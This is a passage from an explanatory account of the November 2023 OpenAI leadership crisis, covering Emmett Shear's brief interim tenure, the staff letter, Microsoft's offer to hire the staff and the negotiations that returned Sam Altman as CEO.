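Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft and that their former colleagues were welcome to follow. Microsoft had been preparing since Saturday. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed the court filings, Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, at 8:25 that evening. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition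 that hiring the whole team would have cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the OpenAI equity they stood to lose. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, so the employees would not have had to start over, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO*, an Associated Press report.

In his deposition, Nadella said that hiring Altman and OpenAI's staff at Microsoft was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than watching the staff go to a competitor. On Monday he told CNBC that he was "open to both options", whether Altman joined Microsoft or returned to OpenAI (Chloe Taylor, *OpenAI's new CEO once labeled himself 'super opinionated'*, 2023). The offer strengthened Altman's position even if he never took it up, because if the talks failed, he and the staff could go to Microsoft and leave the directors in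 charge of a nearly empty company.

### The staff letter and Sutskever's reversal

Staff wrote in their letter that the way the directors had fired Altman had "undermined our mission and company". The signatories threatened to move to the Microsoft subsidiary unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. According to a Financial Times account reposted by Today in the Markets, more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by Monday morning, and all but 20 by Tuesday evening. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in 'Intense Discussions' to Quell Potential Staff Mutiny* (2023) reported more than 700 signatures on Monday. A widely quoted count is 745, or about 97 percent of the staff.

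The revolt was not a reaction to Shear. In the texts that Field describes, Altman asked Murati on Sunday evening whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and she told him it "wouldn't matter". So some version of the letter apparently existed before the staff knew Shear's name. The letter's complaint about Murati's replacement must have been added late, since the board replaced her only that evening.

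Several people with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the staff revolt was the main reason the board gave way. Murati was therefore wrong that the letter would not matter. The revolt's role also limits how much credit Shear or anyone else can take for Altman's return.

Sutskever signed the letter too. He had negotiated on the board's side over the weekend, but on Monday morning he wrote publicly that he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing. Early that morning Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

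She was too optimistic by almost two days. The board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority without Sutskever, but one more defection would have split the board two against two. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, told Bloomberg that he thought D'Angelo was unlikely to give way. Khosla said the path would be smooth if D'Angelo changed his mind as Sutskever had, and that otherwise there would be "a multi-month legal battle". Some investors were already looking into suing the board, though it was not obvious how to sue directors whose duty was to humanity and not to investors.

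### What leverage did Shear have?

Shear had very little power over the staff, because offers of promotion and threats of dismissal mean little to employees who have already said they will quit. The Financial Times reported that when Sutskever invited employees to a meeting to greet Shear, they answered with a stream of middle-finger emojis, and most of the people in the building left.

Shear had more leverage over the directors because they needed him. They had appointed two interim chief executives in three days and had reportedly failed to recruit several other people. If Shear had quit, they would have had to find another candidate during the negotiations, and anyone they approached would have known why the job was open again. Dismissing him would have left them with the same vacancy.

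This leverage mattered only if the directors cared whether OpenAI survived. Murati had told Altman that they did not care if everyone quit, but a person familiar with the talks told the Associated Press that the directors did not want the company to collapse or its employees to go to Microsoft. The directors' behaviour fits the second account better. If they had not cared whether the company survived, they could have stopped talking to Altman and let the staff leave.

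The directors may also have been more willing to listen to Shear than to anyone else at OpenAI. He shared their worries about advanced AI and had taken no part in the firing. The remaining senior executives, led by Murati, Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, were campaigning for Altman's return. When Lightcap or Kwon told the directors that the company could not survive without Altman, the directors could discount it as part of that campaign. The same advice from their own appointee would have been harder to dismiss. There is no direct evidence that Shear gave such advice, or that the directors were more willing to listen to him.

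### Monday and Tuesday

Few documents show what Shear did on Monday after he posted his plan at 1 a.m. That night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees in a memo seen by Bloomberg that managers were talking to all sides but would get no final answer before the next day. She wrote that the parties would speak again on Tuesday morning, "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

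On Tuesday, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) reported that Altman, Shear and at least one director, D'Angelo, were negotiating. Its unnamed sources said that the directors had largely refused to engage with Altman until Monday. That was at least an exaggeration, because Altman texted Nadella early on Saturday that he was on a call with the board. If the talks did become more serious on Monday, the change coincided with Shear's arrival, the staff letter and Sutskever's reversal, so it is hard to tell from the timing who caused it.

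Altman's texts to Microsoft are better evidence of Shear's role. On Tuesday morning he asked Nadella and Scott for a call because he had "a positive update, ish". Later he wrote that a five-member board looked "reasonably positive". According to GeekWire, Shear was then talking to the remaining directors. Altman was updating an ally in private and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Shear's part, so the texts are good evidence that Shear was an active go-between on the day of the deal. They do not show what Shear told the directors.

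By the end of the thread, Altman had proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. GeekWire places this in the evening, but it also gives a time of 2:38 p.m. for a later text in which Altman thanked the Microsoft executives for their "partnership and trust", so one of those times must be wrong. If 2:38 p.m. is right, Altman and Microsoft had agreed on the main terms by mid-afternoon, hours before OpenAI announced the deal soon after 10 p.m.

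### The threat to resign

The same Bloomberg article, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Shear did not plan to "stick around" if the board could not clearly explain to him "in writing" why it had fired Altman. This report is the source of the best-known story about Shear's two days in charge, a stronger version in which he threatened to quit unless the board produced evidence against Altman.

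Other writers then described a stronger demand. Horetski, in *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*, quoted Bloomberg's sentence but described it as a demand that the board "show evidence of Altman's wrongdoing". *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a later summary of the crisis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated that version as fact. The directors could have met the demand Bloomberg described with a letter explaining why they no longer trusted Altman, but to meet the stronger one they would have had to prove that he had done something wrong.

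Bloomberg may have added the words "in writing" later. They are missing from Horetski's quotation of the sentence and from the Reuters summary in Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board, Altman in talks for return of former CEO*. But they appear in The Irish Times' *Sam Altman, OpenAI board open talks on his possible return* (2023), which carried Bloomberg's story before Bloomberg had added the details of who was representing whom. Bloomberg's reporters may have revised the sentence after learning more precisely what Shear wanted, or Horetski and Reuters may have dropped the two words.

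Those two words matter because Shear had written on Monday that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. Gizmodo took the threat to imply that he had accepted the post "completely ignorant" of why Altman was gone. The two reports are easier to reconcile if he was demanding a written account. The directors could have told him their reasons in general terms by telephone on Sunday, then declined to put them on paper. Shear would have had good reasons to want a document, because employees and investors were unlikely to accept his word for what the directors had told him, and a written statement would have committed the directors to one version of events before an investigator arrived.

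Bloomberg's claim that Shear had been "left in the dark" is harder to reconcile with what he wrote. His check may have been cursory, or Bloomberg's sources may have overstated his ignorance, but the most likely explanation seems to be that he found what he heard on Sunday less adequate once he started asking for details. On Sunday the board had sent staff a statement blaming Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", which gave a general reason but no examples.

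The directors did have written examples in Sutskever's memo, but it is unclear whether Shear ever saw it. A person with direct knowledge of the board's position told the Financial Times that the directors were legally constrained during the negotiations, but did not explain how. The directors may also have wanted to protect the people who had come to them, especially Murati, who was by then leading the campaign against them. They told other people no more than they had reportedly told Shear. Nadella testified in 2026 that he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement.

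No named person is known to have confirmed the threat to resign, and it does not appear in the court evidence that GeekWire and Field describe. It is plausible, since resigning was Shear's only strong leverage. The deal came before anyone could find out whether he would do it.

### Chesky and the other negotiators

According to Bloomberg's updated article, Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, was representing Altman, Shear was representing D'Angelo and the board, and Bret Taylor was "playing more of a neutral role". If Bloomberg was right about both Shear's role and his threat to leave, he was negotiating for directors he was also threatening to leave. The two are compatible, and a negotiator who can credibly threaten to leave may find it easier to persuade his own side to compromise.

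Chesky was a close friend of Altman, who had mentored him at Y Combinator in 2009, and was also a friend of Shear. Rogelberg (2025) writes in *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* that this friendship helped Chesky broker conversations between Altman, Shear and the company. In a June 2024 CNBC interview that Rogelberg draws on, Chesky said the hardest moment had been Shear's appointment, because the board had led Altman to believe that he would be reinstated.

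Chesky was on Altman's side. He had urged Altman to "fight back at least a little more" instead of starting a new company, and he told CNBC that Altman's concern for OpenAI had made Chesky "want to fight for him". But Shear trusted Chesky, so Altman's camp could reach Shear through him. Shear's friendships may have been as useful in the talks as his title, and the directors may not have considered them when they hired him.

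The Financial Times gives Shear a smaller part. Two people told the newspaper that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley negotiated jointly, secured an inquiry and kept Altman off the board. Shear appears in one sentence, in which one person says he "also played a key role". Bloomberg instead describes Shear and D'Angelo doing the talking, though the three directors could have agreed on a position and left the two men to present it.

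Altman has supported the higher estimate of Shear's part. In his message to staff of 29 November, published with one from Bret Taylor, he thanked Shear for "a key and constructive role in helping us reach this outcome" and praised his dedication to AI safety (Altman and Taylor). Altman thanked nearly everyone in that message, including the directors who had fired him, so the thanks alone are weak evidence. It is stronger evidence that he credited Shear with helping to bring about the deal, when he could have thanked him only for stepping in at short notice. Altman had been on the other side of the negotiations.

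### The terms of the deal

OpenAI announced on X that it had reached "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with an initial board of Bret Taylor (chair), Summers and D'Angelo (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and there would be an independent inquiry.

Both sides made concessions. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman had wanted the board to issue a statement absolving him of wrongdoing, and the directors refused, Bloomberg (2023) reported in December. The directors had objected to new members who might not stand up to Altman and had resisted resigning as a group, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the outgoing directors pushed to keep D'Angelo partly so that someone at the company would remember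 what had led to the firing.

None of the available evidence connects Shear with the choice of directors. Altman discussed candidates at length with Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. A second GeekWire article, based on an unredacted copy of the texts, reports that Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that he was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept him, and added "it's bullshit but i want to save this". If the Financial Times' sources are right, the three directors set the limits on Altman's own role.

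The inquiry is the only term with a visible link to Shear. The Associated Press's source said that the investigation announced earlier that week would continue. Shear had announced that investigation, so at least one person close to the talks saw the new inquiry as a continuation of his. That is some evidence of a connection, but it comes from one unnamed person, and the Financial Times' sources credit the three directors with securing the inquiry. The two accounts could both be right if the directors held out for something Shear had already promised in public. By Tuesday, though, Shear was no longer the one who would run it, because Altman's proposal put Bret Taylor in charge.

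An inquiry was also a compromise. Altman wanted the directors to clear him, which they would not do, but they would not detail their case against him either. Leaving the question to outside lawyers let both sides sign a deal before it was settled.

### Seventy-two hours

Shear posted on Tuesday night that he was "deeply pleased by this result, after ~72 very intense hours of work". He added that he had not been sure what the right path would be when he arrived, but that this one had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

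Shear's figure of 72 hours is too high. It would mean he started at about 10 p.m. on Saturday, the night before the board appointed him. The deal for Altman's return was announced about 49 hours after the press first reported Shear's appointment, at about 9 p.m. on Sunday. Gizmodo gives 55 hours and 32 minutes without explaining how it got that figure. That would put the start at about 2:30 p.m. on Sunday, close to when the board probably called him. Shear was most likely counting Sunday, Monday and Tuesday as three full days.

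His claim about safety is more open to dispute, and he did not explain it in the post. The best case for it is that the alternative was worse by his own standards. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same systems inside an ordinary company, with no non-profit board above them. The deal kept them under a board that could still, on paper, dismiss the chief executive. But it also removed Toner and McCauley, who had both expressed concern about the risks of AI. Musk's lawyer later asked Nadella why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. Gizmodo questioned Shear's own role, asking what he had done "to call himself part of the solution".

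### When the job ended

By the morning of Wednesday 22 November, Shear had changed his profile on X to "Interim ex-CEO of OpenAI", as Chloe Taylor noted. But the agreement announced on 21 November was only in principle, and OpenAI said it was still working out the details. Altman did not officially resume the post until 29 November, when OpenAI published his message to staff, according to Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.

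OpenAI's announcements do not give the date Shear stopped being interim chief executive or identify who held the post during the eight days in between. Altman wrote in his message that "Mira will return to her role as CTO," which suggests that Murati had been doing another job until then, quite possibly the one the board had taken from her and given to Shear.
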